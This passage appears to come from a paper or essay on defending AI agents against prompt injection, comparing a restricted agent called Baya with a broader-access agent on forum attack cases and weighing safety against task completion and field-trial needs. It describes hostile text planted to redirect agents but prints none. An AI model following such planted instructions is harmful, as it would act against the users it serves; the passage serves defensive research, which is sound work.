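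On the forum attack cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6, neither Baya nor the agent with both kinds of access followed any hostile text, but Baya completed 61.1% of the legitimate tasks and the other agent completed 91.7%. Someone who trusts current models could conclude that Baya's protection had little left to prevent. Supporters of structural limits would reply that the attacks came from a fixed benchmark, and that the design should hold against new ones too. Their argument is stronger for a tool that can do serious damage. For a low-risk task, the lower completion rate matters more.

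No design guarantees that the tracking number is true, so changing the design will not satisfy anyone who rejects every nonzero risk. A user can accept some risk of a false number, check the number by another route, or not use the agent.

A laboratory test alone can't show whether a given rate is low enough. That would take a field trial of a complete phone agent, recording how many hostile messages it encountered, how many changed its actions and how much harm each successful attack caused. Researchers could estimate in advance how many messages would change the agent's actions by letting skilled attackers adapt to the finished product. It is harder to estimate how many hostile messages ordinary users' agents encounter, and none of these studies measures this.
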